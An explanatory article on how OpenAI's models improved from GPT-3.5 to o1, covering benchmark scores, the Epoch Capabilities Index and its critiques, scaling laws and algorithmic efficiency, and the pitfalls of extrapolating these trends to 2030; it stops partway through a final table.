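# AI Progress from GPT-3.5 to o1, and Extrapolating Capability Trends to 2030

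## What were GPT-3.5 and o1, and what does extrapolation involve?

GPT-3.5 and o1 are two families of large language models from OpenAI. A GPT-3.5 model ran ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, when it opened to the public in November 2022. The o1 models, released in the last months of 2024, were OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. The gain in ability over the roughly two years between them is one measurement people can use to estimate how capable AI might be by 2030. Such an estimate requires extrapolation, which means fitting a line to past measurements and extending it into future years.

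### Large language models

A large language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses a neural network, a long series of calculations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next. Software compares the prediction with the actual text and adjusts the parameters slightly to make the next prediction more accurate. Developers repeat this cycle over trillions of pieces of data, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

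A model that has only been pretrained continues documents. Given a question, it may answer it or add more questions, as if completing an exam paper. OpenAI's *GPT‑4* announcement said that the model at this stage needed careful prompting "to even know that it should answer the questions". Later stages of training, called post-training, turn the raw model into an assistant. ChatGPT is a product built around such a model, and OpenAI has changed the model inside it many times. In late 2026, ChatGPT runs on GPT-6 Astra.

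### The models from GPT-3.5 to o1

GPT-3.5 was a series of models (AIwire, 2022). On March 15, 2022, OpenAI gave software developers access to two of them, text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. It presented them as new versions of GPT-3, its 2020 language model, and Codex, its programming model. Both could insert text into the middle of a document, while earlier versions could only add to the end. OpenAI began calling them GPT-3.5 on November 30, 2022, the day it released ChatGPT. A week later, the trade publication AIwire noted that OpenAI had not previously announced GPT-3.5.

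To make ChatGPT, OpenAI (2022) started from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. Human trainers wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and then ranked alternative replies from the model. OpenAI trained a separate model on those rankings and used its scores to steer the chatbot toward replies that people preferred. The conversational format was new, and it let users ask follow-up questions or point out mistakes. OpenAI warned at launch that the answers were sometimes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical".

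GPT-4 followed on March 14, 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models. It accepted images as well as text, although OpenAI did not make image input available to the public immediately. It also did much better than GPT-3.5 on professional and academic exams. OpenAI called GPT-3.5 a "test run" for the training system behind GPT-4, and said that the difference between the two models could be subtle in casual conversation but became clear on complex tasks.

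OpenAI released its next flagship, GPT-4o, on May 13, 2024. ChatGPT's earlier voice mode had used one model to transcribe speech, a second to compose a reply and a third to read it aloud. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) introduced a single network for text, images and sound, which cut the average delay before a spoken reply from 5.4 seconds with GPT-4 to about a third of a second. GPT-4o only matched GPT-4 Turbo, an updated GPT-4, on English text and code, but ran twice as fast at half the price.

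On September 12, 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and o1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model. OpenAI (2024) considered the advance large enough to justify "resetting the counter back to 1" in its naming. The new models worked through a problem at length, tried different strategies and corrected errors before answering. The preview lacked features that users had come to expect, such as web browsing and file uploads, and OpenAI expected GPT-4o to remain more capable for many common uses in the near term.

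The full o1 replaced the preview in ChatGPT on December 5, 2024, the same day OpenAI (2024) updated the model's safety report. Unlike the preview, it could take images as input. Twelve days later, OpenAI (2024) released a slightly newer version to developers. This version used on average 60% fewer reasoning tokens than o1-preview for a given request, and developers could set how long it reasoned.

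### How long was "about two years"?

The time between GPT-3.5 and o1 depends on which releases you compare. The full o1 came out 736 days after ChatGPT launched, almost exactly two years. Other pairings give gaps of 15 to nearly 33 months.

| Starting point | Months to o1-preview (September 12, 2024) | Months to full o1 (December 5, 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| First GPT-3.5 models (March 15, 2022) | 30.0 | 32.7 |
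| ChatGPT (November 30, 2022) | 21.4 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | 15.0 | 17.8 |

The last row is there because the earliest GPT-3.5 model with a score on Epoch AI's index of model ability is a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo from June 13, 2023. Measuring the gain from a GPT-3.5 score on that index and dividing it by two years therefore combines a later model's score with an earlier start date.

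The choice of interval greatly affects the apparent pace. Suppose that o1-preview scores 30 points higher than GPT-3.5 on some test. That gain is 12 points a year over 30 months, about 17 over 21.4 months, and 24 over 15 months. A projection from the shortest interval is therefore twice as steep as one from the longest, even if both assume that the pace will continue.

Models are also released some time after they gain their abilities. The GPT-3.5 model behind ChatGPT had finished training many months before the public could use it. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported scores for the full o1 on the day the preview came out, twelve weeks before the full model's release. The time between releases roughly matches the time between the abilities only if the two delays were similar, and outsiders seldom know the internal dates well enough to correct for a difference.

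### Benchmarks and computing power

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to score models. MMLU, one of the best known, has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a model's score is the share it answers correctly. Because every model gets the same questions, scores from different years are comparable unless the questions have leaked into the training data.

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its maximum, leaving little room to measure further improvement. Scores then level off, which is easy to misread as a halt in progress. By September 2024, two standard sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH, were saturated, and OpenAI tested o1 instead on the AIME, a competition for strong American high-school students. Harder benchmarks can become saturated too. Epoch AI designed the top tier of its FrontierMath benchmark to stay beyond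 the reach of existing models, but 80,000 Hours reports that GPT-6 Astra saturated it in September 2026, a little over a year after the tier's release.

The frontier is the best score that any model has reached up to a given date. It never falls, because a weaker new model doesn't change the record. Frontier trends therefore describe the best available system and give little information about the typical one, or about the cheap models that many people use.

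Two kinds of computing power matter for these scores. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It has grown more than fourfold a year since the start of the deep-learning era, according to 80,000 Hours. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* announced a $200-a-month plan that included a mode of o1 that "uses more compute to think harder" about difficult questions.

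A model's score can depend on its test-time compute, the amount of computation it uses to answer. On the AIME, o1 solved 74% of problems with one attempt at each and 93% when a scoring program chose among 1,000 attempts at each. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest test-time compute setting unless it stated otherwise. GPT-3.5 had no such setting, so comparing the two models also means comparing a quick answer with a slower, more expensive one.

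### Linear growth, exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows linearly when it gains the same amount in each period, and exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each period. Two quantities might both start at 10 and reach 20 after a year. If one adds 10 every year, it goes on to 30, 40 and 50. If the other doubles every year, it goes on to 40, 80 and 160. They are equal after one year, but after four years the doubling quantity is more than three times as large. Real measurements scatter around their trend, which makes linear and exponential growth even harder to tell apart early on.

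On an ordinary chart, a quantity that doubles at regular intervals curves upward ever more steeply. On a logarithmic axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 20 is as long as the step from 80 to 160, and exponential growth appears as a straight line. Readers who miss the axis labels can mistake a rapidly accelerating trend for a gentle one.

The doubling time is the time an exponentially growing quantity takes to double. If it is T months, then after t months the quantity has multiplied by 2^(t/T). Training compute that grows fourfold a year doubles twice a year, so its doubling time is six months. Small differences in T build up quickly. According to 80,000 Hours, the length of software and cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. Over four years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies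 a quantity by about 116, and a four-month doubling time by 4,096.

A linear trend can also depend on exponentially growing inputs. OpenAI plotted o1's accuracy on the AIME against compute on a logarithmic axis, and accuracy rose smoothly. If a model gained 20 points of accuracy for every tenfold increase in compute, its accuracy would rise by about 12 points a year if compute grew fourfold annually, and by about 6 points if compute doubled. In either case, the gains would have to slow before accuracy reached 100%.

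### The three steps of an extrapolation

Every projection of AI to 2030 involves three steps. The forecaster chooses a quantity to follow, chooses a curve and the stretch of past data to fit it to, and decides what the projected value would mean in practice. Any of these steps can go wrong, so a projection deserves less confidence than a close fit to past data might suggest. To illustrate with made-up numbers, if each step had an independent 80% chance of being about right, all three would be right only about half the time.

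An extrapolation can depend heavily on which quantity it tracks. GPT-4o was a modest advance in scores on English text but a large one in price and the speed of spoken replies. The step from GPT-4o to o1-preview looks equally uneven. When OpenAI asked human trainers to compare anonymous answers from the two models, they preferred o1-preview by a wide margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some tasks that depended mainly on language. A trend in mathematics scores would therefore have jumped in September 2024, while a trend in prose quality might not have.

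To fit a curve, a forecaster has to choose the shape of growth and the data window, meaning which dates and models to include. Epoch AI finds that the frontier on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. Extended over four years, the faster line gains 56 points and the slower one 24. Both are straight lines fitted to real data, so a forecaster cannot choose between them from the fit alone and has to judge whether the arrival of reasoning models was a lasting change of pace. Adding older data to the faster series would not help much, since it would average two periods in which progress may have had different causes.

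Extrapolation can accurately predict a model's loss, which measures how far its predictions of text are from the actual text, but a low loss does not translate directly into particular skills. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss by extrapolating from models that had used 10,000 times less compute. OpenAI also predicted how often GPT-4 would solve a selection of programming problems, but acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to forecast. For example, earlier models had done worse on one test as they grew larger, and GPT-4 reversed the pattern.

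A high test score also doesn't establish that a system can do a job. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, o1 outscored the experts with PhDs whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison. OpenAI cautioned that o1 was not more capable than a PhD "in all respects", only better at some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve. Forecasts for the 2030s require a larger inference. 80,000 Hours concludes from current trends that a "digital worker" able to do most virtual jobs could exist by the early 2030s. Deriving that date from a trend requires deciding which results on which tasks would be enough to show that a system could do the work.

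## How much better was o1 than GPT-3.5?

Between GPT-3.5 and o1, OpenAI's models improved most at mathematics, programming and science, and least at writing. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the gain was about 30 points, a quarter more than the later gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The timing of the gain is less certain than its size, because the index shows two jumps with a pause between them, but several individual tests show no pause.

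### The scores, model by model

The table below combines scores from several sources. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (March 2023) gives exam and benchmark scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (September 2024) does the same for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1. The HumanEval scores for GPT-4o and o1-preview come from OpenAI's launch announcements for GPT-4o and o1-mini. The GPQA Diamond scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 come from *GPQA* (Rein, Hou and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the test.

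| Test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 70.0% | 86.4% | 88.0% | 90.8% | 92.3% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 48.1% | 67.0% | 90.2% | 92.4% | – |
| Codeforces (contest rating) | 260 | 392 | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 57.1% | 92.0% | – | – | – |
| AIME 2024, one attempt | – | – | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 28% | 36% | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
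| Uniform Bar Exam (out of 400) | 213 | 298 | – | – | – |

On MMLU, the share of wrong answers fell from 30% with GPT-3.5 to under 8% with o1. Most of that drop came with GPT-4. OpenAI put five solved examples in the prompt for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whereas o1 reasoned at length before answering.

HumanEval consists of problems that require writing short Python functions, and a solution counts only if it passes a set of automatic tests. GPT-3.5 solved just under half of the problems. GPT-4o solved 90%, which left o1-preview little room to do better.

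Codeforces runs online programming contests and gives each competitor a chess-style rating. GPT-3.5's rating of 260 put it in the bottom 5% of competitors, and o1's 1,673 put it at the 89th percentile. OpenAI allowed ten submissions per problem in both reports, but it used different contests, and in 2023 it simulated repeating each contest until the rating settled. Part of the gap may therefore come from the method.

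A model's score can depend heavily on how many submissions it is allowed. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further for programming contests and tested it on the problems from the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. With 50 submissions per problem, the model scored 213 points, which placed it near the middle of the human contestants. With 10,000 submissions, it scored 362, enough for a gold medal.

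GSM8K consists of school word problems that take several steps. GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI had included part of the GSM8K training set in GPT-4's pretraining data, so some of the gap may come from training on similar problems. Both models did poorly on competition mathematics. On the AMC 12, a multiple-choice contest for American high-school students, GPT-4 scored 60 points out of 150. GPT-3.5 scored 30, less than the 37.5 points given for leaving every question blank.

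Students who do well on the AMC can go on to the AIME, where GPT-4o solved only 9% of the problems with one attempt at each. OpenAI also had each model try every problem 64 times and scored its most common answer. This raised GPT-4o to 13%, o1-preview to 57% and o1 to 83%. GPT-4o's score with 64 attempts was still far below o1's score with one.

GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so guessing earns 25%, and GPT-3.5 did barely better than that. The experts OpenAI recruited scored about 70%, between GPT-4o and o1-preview. A vote over 64 attempts raised o1's score by less than one percentage point, so its lead here doesn't depend on repeated tries. Its lead over GPT-4o was much larger in physics (93% to 60%) than in biology (69% to 62%).

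Writing improved least. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both scored 4 out of 6 on the writing section of the GRE, an American test for graduate admissions, and 2 out of 5 on each of two advanced high-school English exams. In OpenAI's blind comparison of o1-preview with GPT-4o, trainers had no clear preference for o1-preview in personal writing. These measures are coarse, and a grade out of 6 could miss a real improvement in prose, but none of them shows a gain close to the one in mathematics.

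### The dispute over the bar exam

GPT-4 scored 298 on the Uniform Bar Exam, which most American states use to license lawyers, while GPT-3.5 scored 213. GPT-4's score was high enough to pass in every state that uses the exam, and GPT-3.5's was too low to pass in any of them. OpenAI placed GPT-4 at about the 90th percentile of test-takers and GPT-3.5 at about the 10th.

*Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) argued that the 90th percentile was much too high. The figure appeared to be based on February sittings of the exam in Illinois, which attract many people who failed the previous July and who score below average. Compared with people who took the exam in July, GPT-4 scored below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it reached the 62nd percentile among first-time test-takers and the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, it fell to the 15th percentile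 among those who passed.

Martínez reproduced the score on the multiple-choice part but questioned how the graders marked the essays. The 85-point gain over GPT-3.5 is therefore better evidence of progress than the move from the 10th percentile to the 90th, though the essay portion of that gain is open to doubt. OpenAI did not publish a bar exam score for o1.

### Why no single benchmark covers the whole period

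A benchmark separates models well only when their scores are in the middle of its range. MMLU and HumanEval separated GPT-3.5 from GPT-4 but had little room for higher scores by the time of o1. GPQA Diamond separated GPT-4o from o1, but GPT-3.5 scored close to chance, so its score reveals little about how far it was from being able to answer the questions. Benchmarks usually saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, and the period from GPT-3.5 to o1 was about that long.

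Codeforces comes closest to covering all five models, because a contest rating has no maximum. But it measures only contest programming, so a forecaster who relied on it would be assuming that this skill represents all the others.

A model's score also varies with how the test is run. OpenAI reported a GPQA score of 53.6% for GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024, but 50.6% in the o1 report four months later. That three-point difference is much smaller than o1's lead, but larger than the MMLU gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4o.

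### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) presents the method behind the ECI, which can compare two models that never took the same test, provided that other models' scores link the tests. Suppose an old model took an easy test, a new model took a hard one, and a third model took both. The third model's scores indicate how much the tests differ in difficulty, which makes it possible to place the old and new models on one scale.

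The method gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score is:

score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped and rises from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty has an expected score of 50%. The slope determines how wide a range of abilities the benchmark can measure. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that with a steep slope, scores change only within a narrow range of ability, where a small improvement can take a model from failing most questions to answering most of them.

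As an example, take two invented benchmarks with the same slope, 0.2 per ECI point. The easy one has a difficulty of 115 and the hard one a difficulty of 135. GPT-4o has an ECI of 128.8, so on the hard benchmark the calculation is 0.2 × (128.8 − 135) = −1.24, and σ(−1.24) is about 22%. Repeating it for the other models gives these expected scores:

| Model | ECI | Easy benchmark (D = 115) | Hard benchmark (D = 135) |
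|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 113.0 | 40% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 90% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | 94% | 22% |
| o1-preview | 135.8 | 98% | 54% |
| o1 | 142.7 | 99.6% | 82% |

Most of the gain on the easy benchmark comes before GPT-4o and most of the gain on the hard one comes after it, even though the same formula and the same abilities produce both patterns.

We can also calculate differences in ability from scores. On the hard benchmark, o1-preview's score of 53.8% and o1's score of 82.3% correspond to values of 0.15 and 1.53 inside the σ function. Dividing the difference of 1.38 by the slope of 0.2 shows that o1's ability is 6.9 points above o1-preview's. In practice, nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand, so a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the scores.

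Ho and colleagues fitted their method to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, excluding models with three or fewer results. The method used no information about release dates or computing power, so nothing in it forces newer models to rank higher.

Because the formula uses only differences between C and D, adding the same number to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the predictions. Neither does doubling them all while halving the slopes. Researchers therefore have to choose the scale's zero point and unit. Epoch AI does this by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 to 150. Since the zero point is arbitrary, GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable.

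A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their ability predicted on a software benchmark and worse on one involving images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) estimated four abilities per model instead of one, and predicted held-back scores much better. However, the data are still too thin to establish four abilities with much confidence. Scores existed for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark, and the method needed extra assumptions before repeated runs agreed on the four axes.

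### Two jumps and a pause

Epoch AI gives the following values, using data from September 1, 2026. The 90% intervals express the uncertainty in each estimate.

| Model | Epoch's release date | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | June 13, 2023 | 113.0 | 105.1–117.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 14, 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
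| o1-preview | September 12, 2024 | 135.8 | 132.2–139.3 |
| o1 | December 17, 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |

o1 scored 29.7 points higher than GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 scored 13.2 points above GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o added only 2.6 points 14 months later, and o1 scored 13.9 points above GPT-4o. o1-preview was almost exactly halfway between GPT-4o and o1.

Most of the uncertainty comes from GPT-3.5's score. If the errors in the GPT-3.5 and o1 scores are independent, the total gain is probably between 25 and 38 points. Using the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which Epoch scores at 118.2 points, would reduce the gain to about 24.

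The pause affected the whole frontier, not only OpenAI. GPT-4 led the index for about a year, longer than any model since, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024, by 0.3 points. Meanwhile, models below the frontier improved quickly. The top score for Meta's Llama models, which anyone could download, rose from 113.6 points in July 2023 to 129.0 a year later. OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o mini reached 126.9 in July 2024, about level with the original GPT-4.

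The pause may have been less complete than it appears in the index, for two reasons. First, GPT-4's own score is uncertain. Epoch lists a June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 121.9 points, more than 4 points below the March original. Measured from the June version, GPT-4o gained 6.9 points in 11 months, which is a moderate pace.

Progress also varied by test. From GPT-4 to GPT-4o, MMLU rose by less than 2 percentage points, which fits the pause. But programming scores showed no pause, as HumanEval rose from 67% to 90% and the Codeforces rating doubled. GPQA Diamond also rose, from about 36% to 51%. Differences in test conditions may explain some of these gains, but probably not all of them.

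The second jump also looks less abrupt next to other companies' models. In October 2024, Anthropic released an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had no reasoning training and scored 134.3, 1.5 points below o1-preview. The full o1, released in December, was the first to have a clear lead.

### How fast was that per year?

This table gives the yearly rates for different pairs of models, calculated from Epoch's values and release dates. Two rows pair GPT-3.5 Turbo's June 2023 score with earlier starting dates for GPT-3.5.

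| Start | End | Points gained | Years | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GPT-4o | 2.6 | 1.17 | 2.2 |
| GPT-4 | o1 | 16.5 | 1.76 | 9.3 |
| GPT-3.5, from March 2022 | o1 | 29.7 | 2.76 | 10.8 |
| GPT-3.5, from ChatGPT's launch | o1 | 29.7 | 2.05 | 14.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 version | o1 | 29.7 | 1.51 | 19.6 |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 13.9 | 0.60 | 23.2 |

The table has no row from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 because, by Epoch's dates, GPT-4 came out three months before the version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that has a score. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* extends the index back to December 2021 but advises caution with estimates from before 2023.

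The rate from GPT-4 to o1, 9.3 points a year, is the best supported. Each model was at the frontier when it came out, and each has its own score. The interval contains one pause and one jump, while the interval from GPT-3.5 to o1 contains one pause and two jumps. If progress comes in jumps, measuring from just before one jump to just after another exaggerates the long-run pace. Over five years, 9.3 points a year adds up to 47 points, and 19.6 points a year adds up to 98.

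### The November 2026 revision

All of these values come from the method Epoch AI used until November 4, 2026, when *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Álvarez and Barry, 2026) introduced a new one. The new method keeps the same three quantities, ability, difficulty and slope, but calculates a range of plausible values for each. Epoch AI now reports the mean of that range as a model's ECI, with an interval that contains 90% of the probability. The stated aims were better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models.

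The new method can change the central values as well as the intervals. It models the scatter of scores with a beta distribution, which cannot produce a score of exactly 0% or 100%, so perfect scores must be clipped to slightly below 100%. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, identified this clipping as a weakness.

Clipping might matter because, on the logistic curve, going from 99% to 99.9% takes as large a rise in capability as going from 50% to 91%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.2, that rise is more than 11 ECI points, although a model's other scores would normally keep its overall ECI lower. Any effect on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 should be mostly indirect, through the difficulties and slopes of benchmarks on which newer models score 100%.

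Ordinary updates have moved the values only slightly. Converting Ho and colleagues' 2025 estimates to the current scale puts GPT-4 at 125.0, GPT-4o at 129.0 and o1 at 141.2. All three are within 1.5 points of the September 2026 values, although Epoch had added many models and benchmarks in between. A change of method could have a larger effect than new data, so the 29.7-point gain applies only to the older method, and it would be a mistake to mix old and new values in one calculation.

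### Are all ECI points the same size?

Calling one period faster than another assumes that a point means the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on the ECI should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability, including the ECI, has equal units. If he is right, scores can rank models but cannot establish how large the gaps between them are.

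The spacing of ECI scores depends on Epoch's choice of a logistic curve, whereas one degree on a thermometer is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale. On Epoch's curve, with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% counts as two. Lewis notes that a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% fits the same data almost equally well, but concedes that the choice makes little difference to the overall picture.

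Lewis's larger concern is that researchers design new benchmarks around the models of their time. If newer benchmarks have steeper slopes, the same gain in ability produces a larger rise in scores. The ECI can distinguish steeper slopes from larger gains in ability only by assuming that every benchmark follows a curve of the same basic shape. Without that assumption, the data determine the order of the models but not the distances between them.

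There is some evidence that the tests changed at the relevant time. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as earlier ones, or about twice as steep without a part of the method that pulls slopes toward zero. Many of the new benchmarks test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are o1's main strengths, so the jump to o1 might partly reflect a change in what the index measures. Lewis calls this evidence "far from conclusive". Older benchmarks might, for example, have shallower slopes because recent models score near the maximum on them.

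Even if units of test performance were equal, they would not be equal units of ability. For example, if Codeforces ratings follow the usual chess formula, the 1,413-point gap between GPT-3.5 and o1 implies that o1 would beat GPT-3.5 about 3,400 times for every loss, but few people would conclude that o1 was 3,400 times as good at programming.

The best reply is more modest than Epoch's claim about impressiveness. Within the ECI's formula, a point has a fixed meaning on any one benchmark. With a slope of 0.2, ten extra points multiply the odds of a correct answer by about 7.4, whether the model starts at 100 or 140. We can also say that one period was faster than another even if the units are somewhat unequal, as long as the distortion isn't large enough to reverse the comparison.

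The two jumps are nearly equal on the ECI, but that depends on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of tasks that models could complete. If we assume that true ability doubles every 5 points and set GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1, then GPT-4 is at 6.3, GPT-4o at 9.0 and o1 at 62. On this scale, the jump from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 is about 5 units and the jump from GPT-4o to o1 is about 53. Progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is still much slower than progress between GPT-4o and o1, at about 2 units a year against 88.

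A second test roughly corrects for Lewis's finding about slopes by dividing the gain from GPT-4o to o1 by 1.5 or 2. The remaining gain is 9.2 or 6.9 points, which is about 15 or 12 points a year. Both rates are still more than five times the rate between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Steeper benchmarks could explain part of the speed-up, but a distortion of this size would not explain all of it.

The contrast between the two periods is more sensitive to the uncertainty about GPT-4. Starting from the June 2023 version raises the earlier rate from 2.2 to 7.5 points a year. With the correction for slopes as well, the later rate is only about 1.5 to 2 times the earlier one. The case for a stall followed by a surge therefore depends at least as much on how well Epoch has measured GPT-4 as on whether Epoch's points are equal in size.

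## What caused the gains?

The two jumps between GPT-3.5 and o1 had different causes. The jump to GPT-4 probably came mostly from a much larger pretraining run. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 came from reinforcement learning on reasoning, which made it worthwhile for a model to think longer before answering. During the pause between the two jumps, better training methods seem to have lowered the cost of models more than they improved their capability. OpenAI has disclosed little about the size of these models or the computing power they used, so most available figures are outside estimates.

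### Pretraining scale

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, its error at predicting text, from the size of the training run. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

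Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, since nobody can predict exactly what a writer will put next. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is the extra loss from having too little text. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D operations, so with fixed compute a larger model has to train on less text.

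Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a chart and found that the original constants fitted them poorly. The fitting software had stopped too early. It had also produced error ranges so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The corrected formula is:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Gopher and Chinchilla, for example, used about the same training compute, but Gopher had four times as many parameters and Chinchilla trained on nearly five times as much text. The last column shows a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's compute, divided equally between parameters and text.

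| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Ten times Chinchilla's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 221 billion |
| Tokens of text | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion | 4.4 trillion |
| Loss from limited parameters | 0.0503 | 0.0815 | 0.0546 |
| Loss from limited text | 0.1321 | 0.0752 | 0.0493 |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.8172 | 1.8172 | 1.8172 |
| Total loss | 1.9996 | 1.9739 | 1.9211 |

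Chinchilla has the lower loss because Gopher was too large for the amount of text it trained on. Under an earlier scaling law, from 2020, a tenfold increase in compute called for 5.5 times as many parameters but only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. The corrected formula implies about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 had fewer than two. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that this ratio stays nearly constant as budgets grow because the formula's two exponents are nearly equal. The ratio gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a company with many users may prefer a smaller model trained on more text, which costs less to run.

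In this example, ten times more compute cuts the avoidable loss by about a third, from 0.157 to 0.104. Another tenfold increase would bring it to 0.069. Each tenfold increase therefore lowers the loss by less than the one before, even though it adds ten times as much compute.

Pretraining compute grew about a hundredfold at each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4, according to Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*. 80,000 Hours considers this extra compute the biggest cause of progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4. It is therefore also the most likely main cause of the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, though OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model. Growth in pretraining compute then slowed. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* noted in January 2025 that models much larger than GPT-4 had not yet appeared, which is consistent with the pause in the ECI after GPT-4.

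Lower loss does not translate directly into a given ability, because loss is an average over every token in a large body of text. A model can lower that average by getting better at punctuation and common phrases. A real gain in mathematics may barely affect it, because most of the tokens have nothing to do with mathematics. Some abilities also seem to appear only above a certain scale, and larger models do worse on some tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists both patterns as complications to an otherwise smooth relationship between compute and loss.

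Researchers therefore have to test abilities separately. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) notes that Hoffmann and colleagues checked their conclusions on language tasks for this reason. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher, although the formula puts its loss only 1.3% lower. Hoffmann and colleagues could not have predicted this MMLU gain from the formula.

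### Algorithmic efficiency

Better methods let developers train an equally capable model with less compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. Researchers usually estimate that training compute grows about 4-fold a year and efficiency about 3-fold, so effective compute grows about 12-fold a year, or 144-fold in two years.

The threefold figure comes largely from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The paper added a yearly efficiency gain to the scaling law and fitted it to loss scores for more than 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. In the best fit, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a gain of 2.7 times a year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

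Later estimates are higher and even less certain. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho, one of the lead researchers on the 2024 study, guessed that efficiency now improves about 10-fold a year when post-training is included, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an even higher figure.

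The choice of estimate makes a large difference over two years. The table assumes that training compute grows fourfold each year in every case. The last column gives the share of growth, measured in doublings, that comes from extra training compute.

| Efficiency gain per year | Effective compute after two years | Share from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 64 times | 67% |
| 3 times | 144 times | 56% |
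| 10 times | 1,600 times | 38% |
| 50 times | 40,000 times | 26% |

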